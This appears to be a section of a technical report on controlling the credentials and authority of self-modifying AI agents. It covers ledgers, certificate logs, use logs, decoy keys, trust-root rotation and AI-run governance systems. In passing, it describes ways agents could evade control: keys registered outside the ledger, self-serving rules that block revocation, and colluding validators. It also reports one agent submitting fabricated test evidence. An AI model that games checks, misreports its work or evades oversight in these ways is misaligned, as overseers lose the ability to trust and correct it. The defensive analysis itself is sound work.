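Zhu and Wang listed 32 cases and the correct decision for each, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse. Of these, 24 cover changes to six parts of an agent, such as its code, model or memory policy. There are four cases for each part: a harmless rewrite, a reduction in what the agent may do, an increase, and a change that bypasses a control. The other eight concern relations between generations, including the two-successor problem, a reused rollback and a self-issued approval.

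They ran every case through two interfaces, one that calls the ledger directly and one that sends it messages. All 64 decisions were correct. They also compared the protocol with four simpler rules that they wrote to represent common approaches.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| A running session keeps its authority | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Any change to the agent ends its authority | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate changes |
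| Each version must stay within a fixed limit | 29 | Missed copying between siblings and two violations inherited from ancestors |
| Revoking a delegation disables everything below it | 23 | Missed nine violations, some involving rollback or an overlap of old and new versions |
| The full protocol | 32 | None |

The fixed limit does almost as well as the full protocol because three quarters of the cases involve a change to one version, where adding up across versions makes no difference. The fixed limit might be enough for a company whose agent never forks or rolls back. The full protocol's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, since Zhu and Wang designed both the protocol and the cases.

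The crash tests are more informative. Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement to disk. After a restart, the ledger showed the complete old state 12 times and the complete new state four times, always with exactly one generation active. In a separate spending test, one generation used 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

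Zhu and Wang also let two candidates compete to replace the same generation, in 32 different orders. Each time, one candidate won and the ledger then rejected the old generation. But each run issued its commands one after another. The approvals in Khan's study also worked properly in sequence and failed only when requests arrived together, so a company would need to repeat this test with simultaneous requests.

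Zhu and Wang wrote a separate program that checks the records by reconstructing each decision from the ledger's log. It accepted all 64 original logs. They then altered 28 logs, for example by leaving out an ancestor or reopening a used reservation, and recalculated the surrounding hashes so that the logs looked intact. The program rejected all 28 because their events broke the protocol's rules.

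Two further trials used public software that modifies itself. One used OurArk, which treats an agent's code, prompts, tools and tests as one versioned body that the agent can revise and pass on. OurArk's own tools produced a descendant with 162 of its 176 inherited files changed. After the descendant passed its inherited tests in a new process, the ledger activated it, allowed it to take a protected action and blocked its predecessor from taking the same action.

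The second trial used the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhu and Wang made one scripted change with its editing tool, started the changed copy in a separate process and got the same result. They did not run the loop in which agents choose their own changes. In both trials, the ledger ran outside the software. The trials show that the protocol's records work with real programs of this kind, but not how the protocol would perform with an agent that rewrites itself for weeks.

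### Assumptions and missing parts

Zhu and Wang prove that the sum never exceeds the grant, that a cut reaches every descendant, and that no generation can approve itself. The proofs rest on ten assumptions, the most demanding of which is that every protected action passes through the ledger. If the purchasing agent had registered a second key directly with the bank, payments signed with that key would never appear in S, and the ledger would still show a correct sum. The payment service must therefore refuse any payment that the ledger has not approved. The ledger must also classify each action correctly, because it would deduct nothing from the grant for a transfer recorded as a price enquiry.

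Because the prototype has no public-key signatures, any program that can reach the ledger and name V3 can spend V3's allowance. A real deployment would give each generation its own key, preferably stored in hardware, and a short-lived credential that names the generation. An issuer could do this with the methods already described, but nobody has tested them together.

The ledger also cannot undo what it has approved, so a payment approved a second before a cut remains paid. The protocol does not specify which successor must finish what the old generation started. If V2 had promised a supplier payment by Friday, the ledger would record how V3 and V4 divide the money but not which of them owes the payment. One of Gurney's three arrangements fills this gap by making all the successors jointly responsible until one of them performs the task.

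Instances cannot merge, because a generation cannot have two parents. V3 and V4 therefore cannot combine their remaining allowances in one successor. If the company no longer needs two instances, it can let one replace itself and stop the other, but the stopped instance's allowance is then lost until there is a new grant. Gurney lists merged descendants as an open question.

Some self-improving systems, such as the Mendel Gödel Machine, combine branches. The protocol can allow this by requiring a generation to get its authority from a current generation but letting it take code from anywhere.

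However, an ancestor cut traces only how authority was passed on, not how code was copied. If V5 had copied a useful module from V3, and the company later cut V3 because that module was malicious, V5 would keep both its 25 units and the module. The company would have to search the other lines for the same code, and the prototype does not require generations to record where their code came from.

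## Logging which keys are issued and how they are used

The purchasing agent's spending ledger does not record payments signed with a key that somebody registered directly with the bank. To find such a key, the company has to compare records from different places. An issuance log lists every key that an issuer has certified, so the company can use it to find keys that nobody approved. Copying a key creates no new certificate, so to find copied keys the company also needs a use log, which lists what each key has signed.

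### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency, created after the DigiNotar breach, is the best-developed system for logging issuance. It records website certificates in public logs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes an experimental revision. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log, which accepts it if its chain ends at a root on the log's list of trusted roots. The log returns a signed timestamp that commits the operator to adding the certificate, and the website shows this timestamp to browsers. Domain owners, or companies working for them, act as monitors by regularly downloading new entries and looking for certificates they did not expect.

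The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree to keep its operator from quietly removing one. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This last hash is usually called the root hash, though it is unrelated to the trust root. The operator signs the root hash together with the number of entries.

Suppose a log has seven entries with the hashes h1 to h7, and H combines two hashes into one.

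- h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4) and h56 = H(h5, h6)
- h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h567 = H(h56, h7)
- top hash = H(h1234, h567)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the fourth entry, the proof consists of the hashes h3, h12 and h567. The verifier hashes the entry to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h567 to get the top hash. If the result matches the signed top hash, the entry is in the log, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that leads to the same value.

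The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and a tree with n entries has log₂ n levels, rounded up. For a million entries, log₂ n is about 19.9, so the proof needs at most 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes at most 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more hash.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose a monitor saved the top hash, h1234, when the log had four entries. To check the seven-entry version, it needs only h567. It combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new top hash. If the operator had changed the second entry in the meantime, the comparison would fail. Other starting points need more hashes, but never more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1.

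A dishonest operator could still show browsers a version of the log that contains a rogue certificate and show the domain's owner a version without it. Each version would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat every log as a trusted third party and leave the solution to other work. Monitors can expose a second version by comparing the top hashes they receive, and some newer systems have independent witnesses sign each top hash.

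### Refusing credentials that nobody logged

An issuer can hide a certificate by not submitting it to a log, so Certificate Transparency works only if verifiers refuse certificates that lack proof of logging. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the network services company Cloudflare, reports that many browsers require signed timestamps from at least two logs, but most programs that look up internet addresses have no such rule. These programs would therefore accept an unlogged certificate for an address-lookup server.

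The purchasing company's payment service could apply the same rule by requiring an inclusion proof with every certificate. Somebody would still have to check the log entries, as with the outside register of keys, because the agent could log a key that nobody approved.

The log's signing key also needs protection. A signed timestamp is only a commitment to add an entry, so anyone who stole the key could produce timestamps for certificates that never reach the log. An inclusion proof is safer if the payment service checks it against a top hash that someone else has also seen.

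A company with one issuer and a few verifiers may not need a Merkle tree. The payment service could look up each key in an ordinary database that the agent cannot change. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a chain of hashes on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A Merkle tree becomes more useful when a bank or an outside auditor has to check the log without trusting the company's administrators.

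### Comparing keys issued, used and revoked

The company can use both logs and its list of revocations to check each key. Suppose it does this at noon, two hours after revoking several keys.

| Key | In the issuer's records? | Last accepted by the payment service | Revoked? | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K0 | Yes | 09:50 | 10:00 | Nothing is wrong |
| K1 | Yes | 11:40 | 10:00 | The payment service is not enforcing the revocation |
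| K2 | No | 11:15 | No | The key is untracked |
| K3 | Yes | 11:55 | No | Nothing is wrong, unless somebody has copied the key |
| K4 | Yes | Never | No | A helper never started, or somebody is keeping a spare key |
| K5 | No | Never | 10:00 | The issuer's records lost an entry, or the revocation names the wrong key |

K2 is the most urgent because the issuer does not know what the key is allowed to do or who has it. The payment service should block it first, and staff can then find out how the service came to accept it. K5 may also be a risk, because if somebody mistyped the key's identifier, the key they meant to revoke still works. Revoking K4 has almost no downside.

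An untracked key that nobody has used yet would not appear in any of these records. The company can find it only by examining the payment service's list of accepted keys, but can make it useless by requiring proof that a key was logged.

Cloudflare's monitoring service, which covers more than 650,000 domains, makes a similar comparison. It emails customers when a certificate for their domain appears in a public log. Many of these alerts used to concern routine certificates that Cloudflare itself had ordered, but the service has filtered these out since August 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the service now looks up each logged certificate in Cloudflare's own issuance records and sends an alert only if it finds no match.

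Cloudflare's ordering system records a hash of each public key as soon as it generates the key. The engineers could not use the fingerprint that the monitoring service already computed for each certificate, because issuers log a preliminary version before they deliver the finished certificate. The alert would have gone out before the ordering system could record the fingerprint. The purchasing company should also record each key before certifying it, or each of the agent's 48 daily renewals could set off a false alarm.

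Matching by key alone works for Cloudflare because Cloudflare generates a new key pair for every certificate and keeps the private key. It would be less safe for the purchasing company. If the agent obtained a second certificate for a recorded key, with a limit of 1,000 units instead of 100, the key would match and nobody would get an alert. The company should therefore also compare the permissions and expiry date.

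### Finding a copied key

The table cannot show whether somebody has copied K3, because the original and the copy produce equally valid signatures. *DECIM* (Yu, Ryan and Cremers, 2015) proposed a use log for messaging apps, an append-only record that must include every use of a key and that the key's owner can check. For the purchasing agent, a separate signing program could record each order it signs. If the program has recorded 40 orders and the payment service has received 41 distinct ones, somebody has probably used the key elsewhere.

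The agent and the payment service can also number their messages. Suppose both have reached 41 when somebody copies the agent's key and counter. The clone sends order 42, and the payment service accepts it. The original agent then also sends an order 42, when the next number should be 43, which indicates that two parties are using the key. The service has no way to identify the original, so it should suspend the key for both.

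In *Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets*, Milner, Cremers and colleagues examine when such a mismatch proves misuse, so that software can revoke a key without waiting for a person. They show that an attacker with both parties' keys and control of the connection can defeat a plain counter. The attacker can pose as the payment service and exchange messages with the original until the original's counter catches up with the service's, then withdraw.

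A hash chain prevents this. Each message includes a fresh random number and a hash of all earlier messages, so the two sides compare their whole history and not just its length. The attacker cannot undo the changes that the clone's messages make to the payment service's chain, so the mismatch appears as soon as a message from the original gets through.

Milner and colleagues point out two cases that no protocol can detect. In one, the attacker copies a key but never uses it. In the other, the attacker behaves exactly as the owner would, and the owner never acts again. The second case could easily happen by accident with a self-modifying agent. If the company shuts down the original while a forgotten copy keeps running, the copy can continue the sequence without a gap.

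Counters and hash chains can also give misleading results for self-modifying agents. Two copies that read their position from the same database stay synchronized, so they look like one agent. An agent restored from last week's backup sends an old position and looks like a clone, even if it is the only instance. The company could avoid this false alarm by issuing a new key after every restoration.

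The payment service could also detect simultaneous use by allowing only one open connection per key. This requires no change to the messages, but it misses copies that take turns connecting. The service may also wrongly flag a crashed agent as a clone if the agent reconnects before its old connection has timed out.

### Who writes the record?

A use log is only as reliable as whoever writes it. Three parties other than the agent could do so.

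| Who writes the log | What it can show | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's host | What the agent tried to do and who approved it | Actions that bypass the recorder, and keys used on other machines | Anyone who controls the host |
| The signing service | Every signature it produced | Signatures made with a copied key or a different one | Anyone who controls the signing service |
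| The receiving service | Every request it accepted, whichever key signed it | Requests to other services | Anyone who controls the receiving service |

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a host-side recorder for people who run agents on their own computers. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks the agent's permissions and budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. The median time per action was 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. When Zhang altered one of five stored entries without going through PunkGo, the hashes no longer matched. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes but took 19 milliseconds to produce, because PunkGo first loads every hash in the tree. Loading every hash also made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical.

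PunkGo has important gaps as a record of key use. An agent runs commands itself and reports the results, which PunkGo records without checking them. PunkGo also leaves refused actions out of its permanent log, so an agent could repeatedly try forbidden actions without leaving an entry there. Zhang accepts this as a trade-off and suggests logging refusals as an option. An administrator of the computer could also stop PunkGo, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

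Bindschaedler and colleagues address that last weakness by publishing hashes outside the host. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. Every entry includes the hash of the previous entry. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and writes a single hash to a public blockchain. This hash depends on the new tree and all the earlier ones.

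The design was tested by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. Each column of the table adds a layer of protection to the one before, and the figures show how often the system detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle trees | Public anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
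| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain detected every change except those to the final entry, because no later entry contains the final entry's hash. Only the public anchor exposed a second history, because each version was internally consistent. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events was projected to cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

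An intruder who controls the host can rewrite anything recorded since the last published hash, which is up to 100 seconds of activity at one event per second. Anything recorded after the intrusion may also be false. The recorder does not log actions that bypass it, so a payment made with K2 from another machine would leave no gap in the record.

The receiving service is better placed to find K2 because it receives every key used with it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt.

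1. The agent's owner has an encryption key pair. The agent's access token, signed by its issuer, includes the public key of this pair.
2. The service checks the token, performs or refuses the action, and writes a receipt with the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public log.
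4. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's signing key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to reach a real public log, and each receipt was 467 bytes. The owner could check a day's 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

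Figuera acknowledges that a service could collude with the agent's operator, and that a log could return only ten receipts when it has twenty. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that a search returned all the receipts. An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt. No service has adopted Sello yet.

With Sello, a company could find copies of its agent's token more easily than unknown tokens. If somebody copies the agent's token, the receipts for both copies appear under the same hash. But the company cannot search for a token it has never seen, so it would have to download the log and try to decrypt every receipt. If the agent could issue its own tokens, it could also put its own encryption key in them, and the company could not read the receipts.

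The purchasing company can get much of the benefit without the protocol by asking the bank for a daily list of payments and the keys that authorised them. The company would still want a record from the agent's host, since the bank cannot explain why the agent made a payment.

### Decoy credentials

The company can also plant a decoy credential, a fake key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use it is suspicious, so nobody has to compare lists first.

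*Optional Traps*, the November 2026 study in which a decoy led to the revocation of a legitimate agent, tested how much decoys add to ordinary security. A small language model tried to export records from a server. It succeeded in all 20 sessions when the server leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 after the researcher closed the leak, and in all 20 when a decoy replaced the leaked key. The decoy therefore prevented no more exports than closing the leak did, but it let the server identify the attacker and revoke its access in 19 sessions. In two separate sessions, each with a different decoy set-up, another model ignored decoys placed elsewhere and used the real leaked key.

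In a later test with several agents, three of the five attackers used the decoy. The server revoked each one's access at its first use of the decoy, 39 to 59 seconds after serving it, and then denied the 58 requests they made afterward. The other agents kept their access. No attacker exported any records, but this was partly because all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist.

In the test where the legitimate agent lost its access, its instructions contained the correct key, but it used the decoy instead. The server revoked access for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such mistakes.

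A self-modifying agent may be especially prone to this mistake, because it might test any key it finds in a repository it maintains. Moving the decoy away from the agent's normal work would reduce false alarms, but the study suggests that attackers would then be more likely to miss it too.

### Someone has to read the logs

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate issuer, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had issued them by mistake during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

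All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and offers its customers a monitoring service, yet it learned of the certificates only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. It also misclassified the first two reports. The company acknowledged three failures in its monitoring, which did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, produced too many other alerts for staff to review, and was not switched on for all of Cloudflare's own domains.

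Its customers had also stopped paying attention to the alerts. Yang and Nakarikanti quote one who turned them off everywhere because so many were for routine renewals, and who "wasn't even actually reading them by the end". The filter introduced in 2026 should make the remaining alerts easier to notice, but somebody still has to investigate them.

The purchasing company should name a person to handle mismatches and have the payment service block any key that nobody can explain. The agent should not be able to change the software that compares the lists or decides who gets an alert. Even so, a use log shows a payment only after the payment service has received the order. The service could hold the first payment from every new key until the company has compared its lists. But if somebody later copies a key that has passed this check, a payment made with the copy may reach the supplier before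 anyone notices.

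## Who controls the trust root, and the case for letting agents hold their own keys

Whoever can replace the root key that the payment service accepts can bypass the issuer's records, limits and revocations. If one employee has this power, the company depends on that person's honesty and their laptop's security. If nobody has it, the company cannot recover when somebody steals the root key or the key's algorithm becomes obsolete. Organisations with valuable root keys usually divide the power among several people and keep the keys offline, on devices stored in a safe for most of the year.

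A company can require approval from any three of five people in two ways. It can give each person a key pair and have the verifier count valid signatures. Or it can use a threshold signature scheme, in which there is one key pair and each person holds only a share of the private key. Any three people can then produce an ordinary signature without assembling the full private key. Separate keys leave a record of who signed, but the verifier needs software that can count signatures. A threshold signature works with existing verifiers, but it usually doesn't reveal which three people took part.

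### How The Update Framework replaces a root

The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software updates securely, separates its root keys from the keys used for daily work, so the holders of the root keys can keep them offline. The root is a signed file that lists the trusted keys and the number of signatures needed to change the list.

Suppose the payment service used this system. Version 7 of its root file lists five keys, A to E, and requires three signatures. The person who holds E leaves the company.

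1. The company writes version 8, which replaces E with a new key, F.
2. At least three holders listed in version 7 sign it.
3. At least three holders listed in version 8 sign it. A, B and C are on both lists, so their signatures can satisfy both requirements.
4. The payment service checks both sets of signatures and confirms that the version number is exactly one higher than its own. It then stores version 8 as its new root.

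Requiring the old holders' signatures stops outsiders from adding themselves, and requiring the new holders' signatures stops the company from installing a root that nobody can use. A service that has been offline for a year fetches every version it missed, in order, so that each group of holders vouches for the next. Each file also has an expiry date, which limits how long an attacker can keep a service on an old list.

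This cannot repair everything. A thief with three of the keys can sign a version 8 that removes everyone else, and a company that loses three keys cannot sign a version 8 at all. Either way, someone must install a new root by hand on every verifier. The purchasing company could do this in an afternoon, but it should not give the job to the agent, even though the work looks like routine maintenance.

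### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, and programs called resolvers check them. All of these signatures lead back to one root key, the system's "single trust anchor" (Arends, 2026, *Root KSK Rollover 2026*). The non-profit organisation ICANN manages the key through its IANA department.

About four times a year, staff and outside representatives hold a ceremony where the root key signs a set of working keys for the next three months, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The working keys then sign the records. The purchasing company could likewise take its root key out of the safe once a quarter to certify the issuing service.

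To replace the root key, IANA publishes the new key in data that the old key has signed. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives most of the dates for the current replacement.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | IANA generates the new key |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it alongside the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update themselves can begin to trust it |
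| 11 October 2026 | The new key takes over signing |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to mark the old key as revoked |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to stop publishing the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | IANA plans to delete the old private key |

A resolver that updates its trusted keys automatically waits 30 days before trusting a new one. If somebody stole the current key and used it to introduce one of their own, ICANN would have that long to notice. The Update Framework relies on several signatures instead of a delay. A company could use both.

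The switch took place on schedule, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry that relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October. ICANN had received reports that the change affected some systems and was still assessing them. This was only the second change since the key came into use in 2010. ICANN postponed the first from 2017 to 2018 and reported that it caused minimal disruption.

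IANA now aims to change the key every three years, partly so that people and software stay used to the process. It keeps each new key on standby for about two years, which lets it switch early in an emergency. It can also drop a key before anything depends on it, as it did with one from April 2023.

AI-written software may cause new problems when the DNS root key changes. Branscombe (2026) writes in *Key change* that most people would not notice the change unless AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. A program with the old root key copied into its source code works until the switch and then rejects valid data. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake with the company's root key when it writes a helper program. Every verifier should read the root key from a file that the root's holders sign, and the company should practise replacing the key before it has to.

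### Five holders with one assistant

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period, and the five risks are independent. An attacker must compromise three of them. The chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances of four and five gives 0.116%, roughly one in 860. A single holder would carry a 5% risk, so the three-of-five rule reduces the risk about 43-fold.

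A higher threshold would be safer against theft, but holders also lose keys. The table assumes that each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their key.

| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that losses leave too few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

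All these figures assume that the key holders are compromised independently. If one AI system reads and summarises the proposed change for all five holders and prepares the signature, whoever controls that system can get all five signatures. If that system has a 5% chance of being compromised, the risk is back to 5%, even with the keys in five separate safes.

The risk also rises if only some of the holders share an assistant. Suppose two of the five use the same one and are compromised exactly when it is. The risk is then about 0.73%, six times the original figure, because one break-in gives the attacker two keys. If three share an assistant, the risk is 5% again. The company should therefore record which software, devices and suppliers each holder relies on. The holders should also read the new root file on a device that the purchasing agent does not maintain. Otherwise, the screen could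 show key F while the file contains a different key.

### Is the issuer really outside?

An issuing service is ordinary software on ordinary servers, and agents now write and run much of such infrastructure. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models had compromised a hardened test network. The network had no active defenders, but the result is a reason to doubt any separation that relies only on passwords and firewalls.

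An agent can change the issuer by changing something the issuer depends on. It may not need to break in, because each step may be within its normal permissions.

| What the issuer depends on | How the purchasing agent might change it | What separation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Its code | By updating a library that the issuer imports | Fixed library versions, and reviewers whose accounts the agent does not manage |
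| Its build server | By editing the templates for all company servers | A separate build server with its own templates |
| Its administrators' accounts | By running the help-desk tool that resets passwords | A separate login system without automatic resets |
| Its cloud account | By administering the parent account | An account with a different owner |
| Its backups | By managing the storage that holds them | Encryption with a key that the agent cannot use |
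| The verifiers' root lists | By deploying the payment gateway's configuration | A signed root file, and a gateway that somebody else maintains |

To test the separation, the company can list everything the agent can change, then everything those things can change, and continue until nothing new appears. If the issuer's signing key, records or approval rules are on the list, the issuer is inside the governed system.

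The company also has to check that the controls still work. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), written by the designers of a commercial control system, describes a component that was supposed to verify records but verified none for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and a disconnected program produces no errors. The purchasing company could catch this kind of failure by regularly sending its issuer a request that the issuer should refuse, and raising an alarm if no refusal arrives.

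### Recovering from a break-in at the issuer

After a break-in like DigiNotar's, revoking rogue certificates one at a time is likely to miss some. An offline root allows a better response, because an intruder on the network cannot use it.

1. The company tells every verifier to stop accepting the old issuing key. This cuts off every credential the key signed, including those missing from the records.
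2. Staff build a new issuing service without copying accounts, software images or secrets from the old one, and close the route the intruder used.
3. The root's holders certify the new service's key.
4. The new service checks every agent again and grants fresh credentials. At 67 certificates a second, 10,000 agents would take two and a half minutes.
5. Staff search each verifier for keys that it accepts without the issuer, such as a second key on the bank account.

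Recovering the records will probably take longer than issuing the certificates. The intruder may have approved a helper in the issuer's register, and if staff restored the latest backup, the new service would accept that approval. They need a backup that they can confirm predates the intrusion. Oswal and Cadeddu's system links its records by hashes and signs them with keys that cannot leave a key-management service. They acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. Anyone with an earlier exported copy could prove the change, so the company should send regular exports to its bank or auditor.

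The root's holders can also limit the damage in advance by giving the issuing service a certificate that lasts three months and covers only names within the company. The payment service should keep its own ceiling of 100 units a day and its own list of approved suppliers, so that a forged credential cannot change either.

### Control systems that govern themselves

A large company cannot run all of this by hand, so the control system will include automation, some of it AI agents. In Oswal and Cadeddu's control system, agents reconcile identity records and deliver evidence to customers. These agents get credentials from the same issuer as the customers' agents and send each action to the same policy check, and an operator can stop them with the same switch. To keep a customer's policy from authorising an internal action by mistake, the system puts internal actions in a separate category and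 accepts them only over connections that prove an internal identity.

This removes the hidden administrator account that many control systems have, but it does not settle who controls the system, because operators still write the policies and run the signing service. Oswal and Cadeddu make a similar point, noting that a flawed mechanism is still flawed when applied to its makers. Four of their five components are running in private pilots, and they report no measured results.

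*Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) goes further and lets the rules govern changes to themselves. It describes a system for controlling software projects that keeps requirements, designs and rules in one file. A program called the kernel checks every proposed change, including changes to the rules, against the current rules before saving it. A rule marked immutable cannot be removed or weakened.

Three groups of AI models, Claude, Gemini and Codex, built a system of about 100,000 lines this way, while a human decided on the architecture. One agent submitted made-up evidence for features it had never tested. In response, Gorinevski required evidence to come from registered sources and had the server run the tests and compute the hashes itself.

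In a three-step test, Nidus accepted a new immutable rule, rejected a change that broke it, and blocked its removal. In a broader test, Gorinevski tried to delete 49 elements from a test project, and Nidus blocked only 32 of the deletions. It allowed the deletion of all ten rules because nobody had marked them immutable in that project. The real project does mark them, but the result shows that their protection depends on that single setting.

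Nidus also assumes that nobody tampers with the kernel or colludes from inside, and Gorinevski claims no protection against either. With a self-modifying agent, that is the main threat. Nidus also treats additional rules as safe because they only restrict what can happen next. This is a problem for keys, because revoking a key and replacing a root are actions that a new rule could restrict. If an agent could add a rule that every revocation needs a report from the agent, the rule would protect the agent by limiting when the company can revoke keys.

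*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that binds an agent at first start-up to its hardware, a signed policy and the founding authority's public key. Changing the policy requires approval from three of five validators, which are also AI agents, each with its own copy of the enforcement software. After approval, Aegis seals the new policy and declares a new trust root.

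The calculation for five holders also applies here. If all five validators run the same language model, one persuasive argument may sway them all. Replacing one of the models could be hard to detect from its behaviour, since Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) found in *Governable Individuals* that a set of governance tests could not distinguish two frontier models. Mazzocchetti rotates the membership after every 10,000 decisions to make capture harder, but accepts that collusion and capture remain possible.

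The three-vote rule also has a flaw that does not depend on AI. A single malicious validator could leave different verifiers with different roots, although Mazzocchetti states that the system stays safe with one. Two groups of three drawn from five may share only one member, and if that member approves two conflicting policies, each policy can collect three votes. Requiring four votes would prevent this, because any two groups of four share at least three members, at least two of whom would be honest. The holders of a three-of-five root file face the same problem if one of them signs two different versions 8.

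In Mazzocchetti's tests, the system detected tampering with its policy and shut down. Verifying the proof took a median of 238 milliseconds. The published results do not cover colluding validators, and the source code is not public.

| Design | Who can change the rules | What the agents must not be able to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu's control system | The operators | The policies and the signing service |
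| Nidus | Agents and people, within the existing rules | The kernel |
| Aegis | Three of five AI validators | The validators' models and enforcement software |
| Qin and colleagues' scheme for robots | The operator, by signature | The operator's key and the program that judges each action |

Qin and colleagues keep the decision with a human organisation. A robot may learn new skills without permission as long as their effects stay within a fixed boundary. Widening the boundary requires a signature from the operator's key and changes a public hash that identifies the robot. Of the four designs, this one fits a trust root best, because the agents take no part in approving their own authority. AI validators could still be a useful extra check. If they can only block a change, and people must still sign it, a captured validator can delay the change but not install a root.

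### The case for agents that hold their own keys

Everything so far assumes that someone other than the agent should decide which keys to trust. The alternative is sole custody, in which only the agent holds its private key and nobody else can replace that key.

Supporters of letting agents hold their own keys can point to real weaknesses in outside control. The purchasing agent's name, spiffe://company.example/purchasing, belongs to the company. If the company sells the division or goes bankrupt, the agent loses its name and the record it has built up with suppliers. An operator that can certify a new key under the agent's name can also impersonate the agent, so a supplier in a dispute cannot be sure whose signature it has. An outage at a central issuer can stop every agent, and a break-in there can compromise them all.

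These weaknesses matter most when agents from different companies deal with each other and have no issuer that both sides trust. Public blockchains already let a program hold money and sign transactions with its own key, without an issuer.

Suzuki (2026) built the most thorough version of this idea in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*. An agent's identity is normally a label attached from outside, so an operator can swap the program behind the label. Suzuki instead computes the agent's neural network from its private key, so a different key gives a different network.

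When the agent registers on the blockchain, a zero-knowledge proof shows that its public key and a hash of its network's weights come from the same secret, without revealing the secret. At each later step, the agent submits a signature and a proof that the registered network computed the step from the last recorded state. A program on the blockchain checks both and rejects the step if the weights, the key or the previous state is wrong.

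The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network of the Solana blockchain. Its host computer had to resume it twice, and the blockchain rejected none of its steps. In separate attacks that Suzuki scripted, the blockchain rejected a substituted network and a signature from the wrong key.

The design also prevents copies of the agent from building separate histories. If two copies submit a next step from the same state, the blockchain accepts the first and rejects the second. Zhu and Wang's ledger achieves something similar.

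However, the network is untrained and has only 416 weights, compared with billions in a language model. Its weights are effectively random and stay fixed, though an extension lets them change in separate steps, each with a new proof. A trained model's weights come from data and cannot be computed from a key. The design that gives Suzuki's agent its firm identity therefore rules out most of what makes a self-modifying system useful.

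It also depends on outsiders more than the term "sole custody" suggests. The key is on a host computer, and Suzuki acknowledges that whoever operates the host can halt or seize the agent. The agent also needs someone to keep it running, generate its proofs and, in one extension, supply signed data about its surroundings.

The agent also cannot rotate its key without becoming a different agent on the network. If a thief copies the key, the blockchain cannot distinguish the thief from the agent, and no issuer can revoke the key. The agent is limited to elliptic-curve signatures, which Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, expect a sufficiently powerful quantum computer to break.

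### Agents that pay for themselves

Another of Suzuki's extensions charges the agent a small amount for each step, and the agent cannot continue once its account is empty. The agent does not earn money or reproduce. Suzuki plans to work on replication but warns about combining self-replication with self-funding.

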